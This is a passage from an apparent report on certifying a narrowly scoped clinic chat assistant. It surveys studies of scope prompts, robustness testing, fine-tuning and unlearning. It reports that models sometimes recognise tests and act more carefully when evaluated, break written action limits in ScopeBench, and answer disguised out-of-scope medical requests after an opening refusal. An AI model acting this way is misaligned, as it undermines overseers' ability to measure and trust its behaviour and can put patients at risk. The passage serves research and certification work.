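Some driving systems now also run on general models, and researchers have tried to set measurable limits for them. A vision-language-action model takes in camera images and returns a path for the car and a written explanation, for example that the vehicle in front is braking. In *When and How Severely*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) tested one such model, Alpamayo R1, on 1,996 clips of real driving. Both work for NVIDIA, which made the model. They altered each clip in eight ways: four strengths of random pixel noise, two of fog, one darkening and one brightening. This gave 15,968 comparisons with the original clips.

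They measure error as the distance between the predicted path and the correct one, and define the safe noise limit as the strongest noise at which the model's average error stays within 15% of its error on clean clips. The limit was 50 for all the clips together, and also for lane keeping and following another vehicle. Passing, right turns, stop signals and intersections stayed within the 15% allowance even at 70, the strongest noise tested. Edging around an obstacle had a limit of only 30, though that result is based on just seven clips. A single limit for "sensor noise" would therefore be too strict for some manoeuvres and perhaps too loose for others.

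The two researchers also measured how severe the failures were. In 5,443 of the comparisons, the alteration changed the model's written explanation, and the path moved by 21.8 metres on average, compared with about 4.1 metres in the rest. They sorted these larger shifts into six severity bands. At stop signals, 11.8% of the cases fell into the two worst bands, compared with 2.9% in lane keeping. The model tolerates more noise at stop signals, but its failures there are more often severe, so the researchers propose that an ODD should state both a noise limit and a severity rate for each scenario.

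Some of the difference in the noise limits may come from how the limits are defined. On clean clips the model was off by 2.47 metres at stop signals and 1.31 metres in lane keeping, so a 15% allowance is 37 centimetres at stop signals and 20 centimetres in lane keeping. Priyadershi and Frtunikj themselves call the 15% arbitrary. The model never controlled a car, and they had no record of collisions or near misses to check their severity bands against.

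The study is relevant to the in-domain claim because it shows how well performance holds up under stated conditions. It also helps with the boundary claim by providing a number that a monitor can check for. The clinic could partly copy this approach, for instance by measuring how spelling mistakes affect the assistant's performance. But a check for spelling mistakes would not catch a correctly spelled question about insulin.

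*Towards Systematic Qualification of Vision-Language Models for Automotive Perception Systems* (Mahawatta Dona, Rokanas and colleagues, 2026) tested the in-domain claim directly by showing three general models 1,000 daytime images from a car's front camera in Boston. The models had to list the vehicles and pedestrians on the road and the colour of any traffic lights, and two people labelled the same images by hand. GPT-4.5 produced a fully correct list for 28.7% of the images, GPT-4o for 22.9% and the open model LLaVA for 7.8%. The models overlooked things more often than they invented them. GPT-4o, for example, made 2,123 omissions and 154 inventions.

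The scoring was strict, since a single miscounted car in a queue made the whole list wrong. All three models are now old, so the percentages are a poor guide to current ones. Still, a certifier would want this kind of test for the in-domain claim, and these models would have failed it. The tests left out night and bad weather, so the results provide no evidence for the boundary claim.

Neither study addresses the unused-function claim, because a path for a car or a list of permitted objects leaves a model little room to use its other abilities.

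### Letting records or a search draw up the list

A developer who cannot list the conditions in advance could derive them from records of past use. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* treats each recorded situation as an anchor point with an influence αᵢ, which is 1 at the point itself and fades towards 0 with distance. A new situation x receives the score

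α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x)),

where N is the number of anchor points. The score is close to 1 if x lies near even one of them, and x counts as inside the ODD if its score reaches a set threshold.

The tests used artificial data and early versions of the two halves of an aircraft collision-avoidance system, one for vertical and one for horizontal manoeuvres. They did not involve a general model or cars. More than 99% of the points that the method placed inside the ODD belonged there. But at the chosen threshold it recognised only 59% of the true ODD for the vertical half and 46% for the horizontal half, because the recorded data did not cover the rest.

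To use this method, the clinic would first have to turn messages into numbers. A language model can do this, placing messages with similar meanings near each other. A monitor could then flag a message unlike anything in the clinic's records, which would help with the boundary claim but do little about insulin. According to the paper, the method finds where data are dense, not where conditions are safe, so a hazardous condition that appears in the records stays inside the ODD. Patients often ask about their medicines, and an ODD derived from their old chats would include those questions.

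Hodge and colleagues automate the search for unknown hazards. One language model designs a test, a second criticises it, and a simulator runs the revised version. If the system under test does badly, the first model writes similar tests. Otherwise, it writes a different kind of test. They used two different models because a single model approved its own work too readily. They tested a small simulated robot that had to visit numbered tiles in order without hitting obstacles.

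Hodge and colleagues compared 512 layouts designed by language models with two sets of 512 random ones, running each layout 50 times because the robot doesn't always act the same way. The robot failed and collided more often on the language models' layouts. On one, which had a dense cluster of obstacles near the start, it had 89 collisions in 50 runs and ran out of time in 15 of them. A second layout of the same type caused 144 collisions, so the researchers could name the cluster as a triggering condition and move it into the known hazardous area. However, the search usually chose the maximum number of obstacles and tiles, tended to put obstacles along eight compass directions, and covered less of the room than the random layouts did. The researchers say no absolute measure of coverage exists for this kind of search.

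The same loop could work for the assistant, with one model writing patients' messages and another checking that they sound like patients. It would probably find dangerous phrasings that the clinic's staff had missed, so it is useful for trying to disprove the boundary and unused-function claims. But because the loop is designed to find failures, the proportion of its tests that fail doesn't estimate how often the assistant will fail in use. The clinic needs a sample of ordinary chats to estimate that rate.

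### How many clean trials

Suppose a supplier sells the assistant to 40 clinics with 5,000 chats a year each, or 200,000 a year altogether. The clinics will tolerate one harmful answer between them in ten years. Patients will have 2 million chats in that time, so the target failure rate is 1 in 2 million chats.

If each chat has a probability p of producing a harmful answer, and the chats are independent, the probability of seeing no harmful answer in n test chats is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

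(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, and so

p ≈ 3 / n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. To lower the bound to 5 in 10 million, the supplier needs 3 / 0.0000005 = 6 million test chats with no harmful answers. At 200,000 chats a year, the clinics would take 30 years to produce that many.

An assistant that exactly met the target would have only a 5% chance of passing the test. One that was ten times better would pass about three times in four. If the supplier allows one harmful answer in the test, the number of chats it needs rises to about 9.5 million.

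The supplier can run fewer trials if it knows which chats are dangerous. Perhaps only 2% of patients take insulin or blood thinners. They would account for 40,000 of the two million chats, so the target for those chats is one harmful answer in 40,000, and 120,000 trials without a harmful answer would be enough. This works only if the other 98% of chats produce no harmful answers. The supplier would have to argue for that separately, and an unexpected hazard could make it false.

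Someone also has to grade the replies. Reading 6 million of them at 30 seconds each would take 50,000 hours, so the supplier would want a model to do it. In one trial, Mahawatta Dona and colleagues had GPT-4o check LLaVA's lists of traffic objects for consistency. It flagged 305 of the 310 answers that they counted as wrong, but also 633 of the 690 that they counted as right. With a grader like that, people would still have to read nearly every reply. A more lenient grader might consistently miss a certain kind of bad reply, such as one that mentions what most patients do with their insulin, and a test that found no failures would then be very weak evidence that there were none.

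A small sample can still show that a product is unsafe. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) describes 30 trials of a language model that controls a car. The model refused some commands and occasionally responded far too slowly, which was enough to undermine the safety argument. If all 30 trials had gone well, they would have shown only that the failure rate was probably below 10%.

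### Which trials, and of which model

The rule of three holds only if the test chats resemble the chats that patients will have. If one patient in 1,000 pastes in another hospital's leaflet, and the assistant then gives dosing advice one time in 100, the overall failure rate is 1 in 100,000. That is twenty times the target and means about twenty harmful answers in ten years. If the testers never paste in a leaflet, they can run 6 million chats without a failure and wrongly conclude that the assistant meets the target. Another 6 million similar chats would only make them more confident in that conclusion. A thousand chats drawn at random from real patients would be far too few to show that the assistant meets the target, but they'd probably include a pasted leaflet, and somebody might notice it.

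According to *ReactBench-AD* (2026), most driving benchmarks consist mainly of ordinary scenes, and recent driving models do very well on them. *ReactBench-AD* tested four vision-language-action models and two models of a related type on objects that appeared in the car's path. All six reacted weakly, and often hardly at all, a weakness that most existing tests couldn't have revealed. A short round of extra training on edited scenes greatly improved one of the models.

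Trials also have to be independent. The quickest way to get 6 million chats is to write 500 questions and have a language model rephrase each one 12,000 times. An assistant that handles one version correctly will probably handle most of the others, so the test covers closer to 500 situations than 6 million. *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists a similar weakness in its own data, which include many video frames from the same drives.

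Priyadershi and Frtunikj's results allow a rough estimate of how much information is lost by testing several versions of the same clip instead of independent clips. The model's sensitivity to alterations depended partly on the clip. In 26.5% of clips, none of the eight alterations changed the model's explanation, and in 2.5% all eight did. The paper reports a correlation of 0.35 within clips. The usual correction for grouped samples divides the number of trials by 1 + (8 − 1) × 0.35 = 3.45, so the 15,968 comparisons carry about as much information as 4,600 independent ones. With 12,000 versions of each question instead of eight, the loss would be far greater.

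The count also applies to only one version of the base model, the instructions and the leaflet, so changing any of them, even for the better, makes it out of date. If testers find a harmful answer in the five-millionth chat and the supplier rewrites the instructions to prevent it, the new version has zero clean trials. The supplier can rerun the old chats, but they are no longer a fair sample because it has just adjusted the product to pass one of them. It might argue that the new version is similar enough for most of the evidence to still apply. That could be convincing for a small edit to the leaflet, but a new base model may fail in different places from the old one.

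For these reasons, a certifier should ask where the test chats came from and which version produced the replies before asking how many chats there were. If both answers are good, a test that finds no harmful replies is evidence for all three claims together, because it counts a harmful reply whatever caused it. But the test covers only the kinds of harm the graders were looking for.

### When the model can tell that it is a test

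Testing a model on a representative set of messages is not enough if the model behaves differently when tested. Nolan (2025), in *‘I think you’re testing me’*, reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognized when researchers were testing it. In November, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reported more signs that GPT-6.2 Astra knew when it was being evaluated. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes this finding in his review of the card, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. OpenAI had already warned in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings", and that readers should weigh it together with the findings on test recognition.

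The effect on the supplier's calculation could be large. If the model recognised 90% of the test chats as tests and behaved more carefully in all of them, only the other 600,000 would be evidence of how it treats patients. The bound would rise from 5 in 10 million to 5 in a million. The supplier cannot make this correction in practice, because it doesn't know the percentage. Models sometimes mention in their written reasoning that they suspect a test, but they may also recognise one without mentioning it.

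This can matter even if the model isn't trying to deceive anyone, because a message that looks like a safety test may make it more careful. The clinic probably has a milder problem than a laboratory testing for sabotage, since a question about soup looks much the same whoever sends it. The tests for the insulin hazard are easier for the model to recognize, particularly if they are neatly written and name the drug and the dose in the first line.

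Real messages from past patients, with their spelling mistakes and half-finished sentences, contain fewer signs that the assistant is being tested. They work well for the first question in a chat but less well after that, because the assistant's reply will differ from the one the patient originally got, and the patient's next message may no longer fit.

The supplier could avoid both difficulties by having the assistant draft replies in real chats with current patients, with a nurse reading each draft before it goes out. But even if a full year of 200,000 chats produced no harmful drafts, the upper bound would still be three harmful answers a year, which is thirty times what the clinics will tolerate.

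## Experiments on keeping a model in scope with instructions

Before paying for millions of test chats, the supplier could look at published trials of the method it relies on, the clinic's page of instructions, which developers call a system prompt. Several research groups have written system prompts for imaginary products, sent the model requests inside and outside the intended use, and counted how often it followed its instructions. Their results mainly concern the boundary claim.

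### Twenty-one narrow assistants

For *OFFTOPICEVAL*, the largest of these trials, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) wrote system prompts for 21 assistants. One answers questions about bank cards, another books medical appointments, and a third helps patients prepare for medical visits. Each prompt states the assistant's role, what it may and may not do, and how to respond when a user tells it to ignore its rules. It also includes a polite sentence for declining out-of-scope requests, and examples of good answers and refusals.

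The researchers ran these prompts on 20 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and on six closed ones. They used three kinds of request:

- In-scope requests, 50 for each assistant. ChatGPT wrote them, and three people checked that each one belonged to the assistant's job.
- Direct out-of-scope requests. These were 3,351 short multiple-choice exam questions, on subjects from anatomy to astronomy, and every assistant got the same ones.
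- Disguised out-of-scope requests. A language model rewrote each exam question for each assistant so that it looked like part of the assistant's ordinary work but still had the same answer.

The open-weight models got all of these in English, Chinese and Hindi, and the closed ones only in English.

### What the score leaves out

Lei and colleagues combine the results into one score. If A is the percentage of in-scope requests that the model accepts, and R is the average of its refusal rates for direct and disguised requests, the score is the harmonic mean of the two:

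S = 2 × A × R / (A + R)

A harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two numbers, so a model cannot score well by accepting everything or by refusing everything. Meta's Llama-3.3 70B accepted 99.62% of in-scope requests, and refused 69.73% of direct and 4.21% of disguised out-of-scope requests. Its R is therefore (69.73 + 4.21) / 2 = 36.97, and its score is

S = 2 × 99.62 × 36.97 / (99.62 + 36.97) = 53.93.

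The English results for some of the models, in per cent apart from the score, were:

| Model | In-scope requests accepted | Direct requests refused | Disguised requests refused | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 70B | 99.6 | 69.7 | 4.2 | 53.9 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 73.7 | 94.2 | 18.2 | 63.8 |
| Qwen-3 235B | 99.1 | 99.3 | 28.7 | 77.8 |
| Mistral 24B | 73.1 | 99.9 | 76.4 | 80.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku (closed) | 99.9 | 7.9 | 78.0 | 60.1 |
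| GPT-5 (closed) | 99.1 | 98.4 | 63.4 | 89.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (closed) | 94.8 | 99.9 | 99.2 | 97.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (closed) | 99.8 | 95.1 | 95.2 | 97.5 |

Qwen-3 235B has one of the best scores among the open-weight models, 77.77, even though it accepted 71% of the disguised out-of-scope requests. Its score is still high because it handled in-scope requests and direct out-of-scope requests almost perfectly. A model that accepted every in-scope request, refused every direct out-of-scope request and accepted every disguised one would still score 66.7. A certifier should therefore ask for the three rates separately.

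According to the paper's introduction, models miss 12% of direct requests and 71% of disguised ones, but those figures cover only Llama-3.3, Qwen-3 235B and Gemma-3 27B. The second figure also appears to be a mistake. These three models missed 83% of disguised requests, and 71 is the number of percentage points by which their refusals fell when requests were disguised. Across two models from each of the six open-weight families, the average miss rates in English were 30% for direct requests and 74% for disguised ones.

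The strongest closed models did much better, but Lei and colleagues still got versions of ChatGPT and Claude Opus to answer a forbidden coding question by disguising it further. They call a high score necessary but not sufficient.

Refusal rates differed widely between languages, and English did not always have the higher rate. Gemma-3 27B refused 94% of direct requests in English but only 50% in Chinese. Qwen-3 235B refused 29% of disguised requests in English and 62% in Hindi. These gaps support the clinic's plan to test questions in Polish.

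### Longer prompts and reminders

A developer whose assistant answers out-of-scope requests usually starts by adding more instructions. Lei and colleagues tested whether this helps by splitting their prompts into eight parts and adding them one at a time. With only the first part, Llama-3.3 refused 18% of direct out-of-scope requests. It refused 85% with six parts, but only 71% with all eight. It never refused more than 5% of disguised ones. For Mistral 24B, the full prompt raised refusals of disguised requests from 7% to 77%, but it also cut acceptance of in-scope requests from 91% to 72%.

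The researchers then tried adding instructions after the user's message. In one version, they told the model to set the message aside, go back to the system prompt and decide whether to respond. This raised Llama-3.3's refusal rate for disguised requests from 4% to 85%, with almost no loss of in-scope answers, and increased its score by 41 points. In the other version, they told the model to restate the request in its simplest form before deciding, which increased Llama-3.3's score by 23 points.

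These remedies did not work for every model. The reminder made Gemma-3 27B reject 63% of in-scope requests in English and Mistral 24B reject 81% in Hindi. GPT-5 gained about three points from either remedy and still answered roughly a quarter of the disguised requests.

Both remedies also require the model to begin its reply with a yes or no, and this alone may account for part of the improvement. In OffTopicEval's ordinary test, the small model Llama-3.1 8B refused only 25% of direct requests. *PVDetector* (2026) gave the same model a different role and required a yes or no first, and the model refused 99% of questions from the same exam collection while accepting 99.6% of in-scope requests. Because refusal rates depend on the prompt and reply format as well as the model, the clinic cannot look one up for its base model alone.

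Accepting one out-of-scope request can also make a model more likely to accept others in the same chat. In tests of a human-resources assistant, Lei and colleagues sent each model a disguised out-of-scope request that it had previously accepted, followed by further out-of-scope requests. Llama-3.3's refusal rate fell from 99.6% to 53% for direct requests and from 69% to 3% for disguised ones. A test that starts a new chat for every question would miss this effect. If the clinic's assistant wrongly comments on insulin once, it may go on to answer a more dangerous question from the patient.

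That 69% is far above Llama-3.3's average of 4% across all 21 assistants. If the two tests are comparable, the other 20 assistants averaged about 1%. This supports Khlaaf's case for assessing one use at a time, since even with the same model and the same style of prompt, the average is little help in predicting a particular product's result.

### Forbidden requests on the permitted subject

The dangerous requests to the clinic's assistant are about medicine, which is also the assistant's subject. *COMPASS* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested the boundary between allowed and forbidden requests on the same subject, using chatbots for eight imaginary organisations. Each chatbot had a list of what it should and should not do. The healthcare chatbot may give clinic locations and help with appointments, but it must not diagnose, recommend prescriptions or adjust doses. These limits are very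 close to the clinic's ban.

The study tested seven models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. All seven handled at least 97% of plain permitted requests correctly. The average share handled correctly ranged from 13% to 40% for plain forbidden requests and from 3% to 20% for disguised ones. The healthcare chatbot built on GPT-5 correctly handled one of 60 plain forbidden requests and none of the 343 disguised ones.

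GPT-5 had refused 98% of direct requests in the exam-question trial. The most likely explanation for the difference is that an exam question is obviously unrelated to booking an appointment, whereas a question about symptoms looks like something a healthcare chatbot should help with. The scoring also contributes, because Choi and colleagues count a reply as correct only if it refuses and contains nothing forbidden. They found that over 60% of GPT-5's and Claude Sonnet 4's failures on disguised requests began with a refusal and then gave the forbidden content anyway. A test that checked only the opening words would count a reply such as "I can't advise on medicines, but people usually halve the dose" as a success, even though it gives dosing advice.

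Stronger wording barely helped. An instruction to refuse immediately changed GPT-5's result on plain forbidden requests from 13.0% to 12.2%. Worked examples raised Claude Sonnet 4's result on disguised requests from 20% to 34%, but the model then handled fewer of the permitted requests that looked forbidden. Only a separate filter, a kind of guard, made a large difference.

GPT-5-mini graded the replies and agreed with human graders 95% of the time, so grading errors cannot explain a success rate of one in 60. But the organisations and requests were invented, and a real clinic might write a better prompt.

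Some requests fall under more than one rule. A patient who asks whether apple juice is all right with their morning insulin should get an answer about the juice and a referral to the nurse about the insulin. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Policy*, built requests like this for 30 imaginary companies, and nine models mishandled 33.1% of them.

### What is known about newer models

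Nobody appears to have published a rerun of OffTopicEval on models released in 2026. The best models in that trial and in the one by Choi and colleagues date from 2025, so neither trial shows how often current models would fail. The gap between Llama-3.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on disguised requests (4% against 99%) is a good reason not to assume that old failure rates still hold.

The closest evidence comes from *ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026), which tested limits on models' actions. It gave eight models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4-mini, the job of checking a client's computer systems for weaknesses, with written limits on what they could touch. The researchers designed all 30 tasks so that a model could finish only by breaking the limits. Claude Opus 4.8 stayed within them in 70% of runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 34%. The model that stayed within them most often,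 in 87% of runs, could seldom finish the tasks even without limits. Writing the limits as a formal document instead of a casual message did not reliably help.

These figures are probably somewhat too low, because a model judged most of the runs, and when an expert checked 50 that it had flagged as violations, only 36 were. Caldwell and colleagues also describe their design as a worst case, since real tasks usually have a permitted solution. But a patient's question about tonight's insulin may not have one. If the nurse has gone home, the assistant can give the patient what they want only by breaking its rule, so this question is closer to the worst case than a question about soup.

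A model may also break an instruction it can still recall. *Models Recall What They Violate* (2026) describes long chats in which models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, could correctly repeat constraints they had already broken. A certifier therefore shouldn't be reassured when an assistant correctly recites its rules on request.

### Medical advice that broke the rules

*Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output* (Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter, 2025, *npj Digital Medicine*) tested instructions taken from regulatory guidance. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) treats some software that supports clinical decisions as a medical device, including software that gives a specific diagnosis or treatment instruction, particularly in an emergency.

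The three researchers told GPT-4 and Llama-3 to stay on the non-device side of this line, then presented five clinical settings, five times each. When they asked about preventive care, all the final answers stayed within the limits, although Llama-3 sometimes briefly displayed device-like advice before an apology replaced it. A filter in the chat service seems to have replaced the advice, but a quick reader might still have seen it.

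The researchers then asked the models about emergencies, such as a cardiac arrest or an opioid overdose. All of GPT-4's answers and 52% of Llama-3's gave device-like advice. Adding 48 examples from the FDA's guidance to the prompt did not change either model's overall rate.

The samples are small. Llama-3's 52% is 13 answers out of 25, which would be compatible with a true rate from about 31% to 72% if all the answers were independent. They were not, because scenarios were repeated five times, so the uncertainty is greater. Both models are also from 2024. The instructions also conflicted with the patient's needs, because a tool that followed its prompt and declined to recommend emergency treatment during a cardiac arrest might have contributed to the patient's death.

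Weissman and colleagues judged every suggestion clinically appropriate and consistent with standards of care. Some suggestions were suitable only for trained staff, such as giving intravenous antibiotics, and others for any bystander, such as giving naloxone for an opioid overdose. It is hard to accept that every suggestion was appropriate, because their own table includes Llama-3's suggestion of aspirin for an opioid overdose and for anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction, and aspirin treats neither. The table also lists aspirin for a stroke, where it can be dangerous if the cause is bleeding. Much of the advice was still what a doctor would have given, but it was outside the permitted limits.

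### From an out-of-scope answer to a harmful one

Leaving the scope is therefore different from doing harm, and most of the trials measured only whether the model left its scope. An appointment assistant that correctly answers a question about fractions has broken its instructions without hurting anyone. However, *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) points out that advice outside a product's declared function can breach regulatory limits even when it is technically correct.

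Lei and colleagues argue that harmless failures matter because an assistant that answers a forbidden question is no longer under control, and may fail in the same way when more is at stake. But in the two trials that included GPT-5, it was very bad at refusing medical questions despite being very good at refusing exam questions. Refusing obviously off-topic requests is therefore poor evidence of how a model will handle questions about insulin. Answering them is more informative, because it shows that the instructions do not reliably control the model.

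For the supplier, the expected number of harmful answers to out-of-scope requests is

number of such requests × share answered × share of those answers that do harm.

The trials mostly estimate the middle term. Patients on insulin or blood thinners account for 40,000 of the supplier's chats over ten years. If a quarter of those chats include a question about what to do about a dose, the assistant would receive 10,000 such requests. Gemini 2.5 Pro missed 0.1% of direct requests in the exam-question trial. At that rate the assistant would answer 10 of the 10,000, and no more than one of those 10 answers could do harm if it is to meet the target of one harmful answer. But the same model mishandled 75% of plain forbidden requests when it was used as Choi and colleagues' healthcare chatbot. At that rate the assistant would mishandle 7,500 requests, and no more than one in 7,500 could do harm.

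The first condition might be achievable, but the second almost certainly isn't. The healthcare trial matches the clinic's product more closely, so the supplier should expect a result nearer the second figure until it has tested its own prompt on questions from the clinic's patients. To estimate the last term, a clinician would have to grade a sample of the answers using each patient's notes.

The formula leaves out refusals, which can also do harm when no nurse is available.

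## Experiments on what fine-tuning leaves in the model

If written instructions don't keep the assistant to its task, the supplier can fine-tune the base model. Suppose it trains the model on thousands of chats in which the assistant passes every question about medicines to the nurse, and its testers can then no longer get any dosing advice. They don't know what happened to the capability. The model may be declining, meaning it could write the advice as well as before but usually refuses. The capability may be suppressed, meaning the knowledge is still in the weights but the model can't readily use it. Or the capability may be gone.

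These outcomes look the same in an ordinary test, but they differ when testers press harder:

| State of the capability | Rewording the question | A little further training |
|---|---|---|
| Declined | Often brings out the answer | Quickly brings out the answer |
| Suppressed | Rarely brings out the answer | Quickly brings out the answer |
| Removed | Doesn't bring out the answer | Helps no more than it would help a model that never had the capability |

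The last column needs a careful comparison because further training can also teach a model something new. To avoid this problem, Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, chose facts that nobody could work out from one another, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. After an attempt to remove all the facts, they retrained the model on some of them and tested it on the rest. The retraining could not have taught the model the remaining facts, so if it gets them right, they must still have been in the weights after the attempted removal.

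They also define removal exactly. Let θ be the weights before the attempt, U the process that is supposed to remove a fact, and Y the correct answer. The fact is gone only if

I(U(θ), Y) = 0,

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. In other words, if the organization had dated from 1949 instead, the weights after removal would look no different, apart from chance variation in training.

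### Training a model to refuse everything else

The best evidence that training can keep a model in scope comes from IBM. In *Reducing the Scope of Language Models* (2024), Yunis, Huo and colleagues compared a short system prompt with several other methods, mostly on the open model Mistral-7B. They usually used 2,048 examples each of permitted requests and requests to reject.

- Supervised fine-tuning is the ordinary kind, with a set reply for each example. For a permitted request this was the right answer, and for the others it was "I cannot answer that."
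- Preference tuning uses two replies to the same request and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. The researchers preferred the answer for permitted requests and the refusal for the rest.
- A probe leaves the model's weights alone. It is a small classifier that reads the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a request, and decides whether to accept the request.
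- Circuit breakers change the weights so that requests outside the scope disrupt the model's activations.

For circuit breakers, let h be the activations before training and h′ the activations afterwards. On permitted requests, training keeps the activations close to where they were by reducing |h′ − h|². On other requests, it reduces max(0, cos(h′, h)). The cosine is 1 when the old and new activations point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, so training pushes the new ones away from the old direction. The model then tends to answer these requests with gibberish. When the researchers asked one such model for a letter to its younger self, it repeated "words TV" over and over.

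In one test, the permitted requests covered six kinds of task, including summarising, writing stories and judging whether a review is positive. The training examples for rejection covered only two kinds, maths problems and working out the result of a described function. The researchers then tested two kinds of request left out of the training, exam-style questions and general requests such as recipes. Every method also kept the system prompt.

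| Method | Permitted requests rejected | Seen kinds of irrelevant request rejected | Unseen kinds rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt alone | 10% | 70% | 42% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 1% | 95% | 28% |
| Preference tuning | 1% | 100% | 54% |
| Circuit breakers | 10% | 100% | 79% |
| Fine-tuning, then circuit breakers | 7% | 100% | 54% |
| Probe | 19% | 100% | 91% |

Circuit breakers almost doubled the rejection of unseen kinds of request without rejecting any more of the permitted requests. They did even better when the researchers swapped the lists, permitting maths and programming and training the model to reject the other six kinds. They then rejected 100% of seen kinds and 96% of unseen kinds, compared with 33% and 28% for the prompt alone. These are strong results for a small model and a few thousand examples, and most methods still worked well with as few as 128 examples.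 But the figures for unseen kinds are rough because they average only two kinds of request. For circuit breakers in the first test, the reported spread was 23 percentage points either way.

### Why the variety of rejected examples mattered

After supervised fine-tuning, the model rejected 95% of out-of-scope requests of the kinds it had seen in training but only 28% of other kinds, fewer than with the prompt alone. The training examples fit both a rule to reject anything outside the six permitted tasks and a narrower rule to reject maths and programming. The model seems to have learned something closer to the narrower rule, and half of its training was also practice in answering requests.

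With the lists swapped, the model was trained on six kinds of rejected example, and the fine-tuned model rejected 52% of examples from the same two unseen kinds. The permitted tasks had changed too, so this isn't a clean comparison. But Yunis and colleagues also varied the number of rejected kinds while holding the total number of examples fixed. Circuit breakers outperformed fine-tuning when there was little variety, but fine-tuning improved greatly as the variety grew.

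A clinic that trains its assistant to refuse questions about insulin and warfarin may therefore get an assistant that refuses questions about only those two drugs. The training data also needs examples about inhalers, supplements, a husband's tablets and contract law.

The clinic also has to accept some requests and reject others on the same subject. The study tested something similar by permitting only one kind of summary, such as news summaries. All the trained methods did well when their training included other kinds of summary to reject, and circuit breakers and probes often did well without those examples. But when the only rejected examples were other summaries, circuit breakers were very poor at rejecting unrelated requests. The supplier would need examples of both requests that are close to the permitted use and requests that are unrelated to it.

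### Hostile users and generous scoring

Yunis and colleagues also tested the methods against prompts written to make the model exceed its limits. The system prompt and supervised fine-tuning performed poorly. Circuit breakers and the probe did better, though the probe also rejected more permitted requests. They concluded that none of the methods was "even close to perfect".

The activations may explain the difference. Fine-tuning and preference tuning changed them only towards the end of the request, whereas circuit breakers changed them throughout, so there are probably fewer ways to bypass circuit breakers.

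The scoring may overstate the performance of all the methods that produce text. A reply counted as a rejection if a word such as "cannot" appeared in its first 30 characters, whatever followed. The researchers checked this rule by hand on 90 replies, but it would still count a refusal followed by the forbidden content, which Choi and colleagues saw, as a rejection. Gibberish from circuit breakers also counted as a rejection. Gibberish won't give a patient the wrong dose, but a patient who asks about tonight's insulin needs the nurse's number, so the product would have to detect the gibberish and replace it.

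### A thin layer over intact capabilities

The idea that fine-tuning leaves most of a model's abilities in place goes back to Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*. They used small models whose abilities they controlled. One model first learned to count certain letters in a string, mostly the letter *a*. They then fine-tuned it to count *b*, but deliberately made *b* occur exactly once more than *a* in the examples, so the model could take a shortcut by counting every *a*, as before, and adding one.

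Several checks indicated that the model could still count a's and that fine-tuning had added a small part that suppressed this ability, which the researchers call a "wrapper". Deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored the ability. A simple probe could still read the number of a's from the activations. In related models that the researchers had programmed directly, maps of which letters the model was using still highlighted a.

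They also trained the models to count "a" again. The models regained the ability after 100 to 1,000 steps in the most favourable cases and about 3,000 in the least favourable, while models that had never learned to count "a" needed 4,500. The gap between 3,000 and 4,500 is modest. A higher learning rate, which makes each training step larger, could also change the underlying computation when there was no shortcut. The paper's claim that fine-tuning *rarely* alters capabilities allows for such cases.

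A test with simple children's stories came closer to real use. The researchers trained models not to write plot twists. In the most successful version, twists appeared in 12% of stories, the same share as for a control model whose training data had contained none. After 30 steps of training on twists, the first model wrote them in 56% of stories and the control in 31%, so the first model had evidently kept something from its earlier training on twists. However, nearly all the percentages are multiples of a sixteenth, so each may be based on very few stories.

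### Testing the idea on larger models

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B from before and after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They mapped which parts of the model mattered for judging simple statements true or false, such as which country a city is in. For Llama, the maps from before and after training had correlations of at least 0.98. The pattern of activations associated with refusing harmful requests changed much more.

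Whether the knowledge survives depends on how long the fine-tuning lasts. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) taught small models an artificial grammar and then trained them only on sentences that used half of its rules. The models soon stopped using the other rules in their own sentences, but they could still interpret sentences that used them. That ability faded only after orders of magnitude more training.

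The two processes also depend differently on the learning rate, η:

time to suppress ∝ 1/η

time to forget ∝ 1/η²

Halving the learning rate therefore doubles the time until a behaviour disappears but quadruples the time until the model loses the underlying ability. The researchers saw the same difference in a model that had learned two languages and was then trained on only one.

So a wrapper is a fair description of short, gentle fine-tuning, but long or aggressive fine-tuning can do more. The supplier still has little control over what the model loses, because the slow loss came from random drift in the weights, not targeted removal. The model could lose its grasp of Polish before its knowledge of insulin. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) finds that pursuing the last improvements on a new task can cause severe forgetting of earlier capabilities.

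### Methods that try to remove knowledge

Unlearning methods aim to remove chosen knowledge from a model without retraining it from scratch. Deeb and Roger applied their test to three such methods on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. When the methods left the model's other abilities nearly intact, at least 88% of the original accuracy on the supposedly removed facts came back, so most of the knowledge had only been hidden.

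Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, found several different outcomes in the model Yi-6B, depending on the method and on how hard they pushed it:

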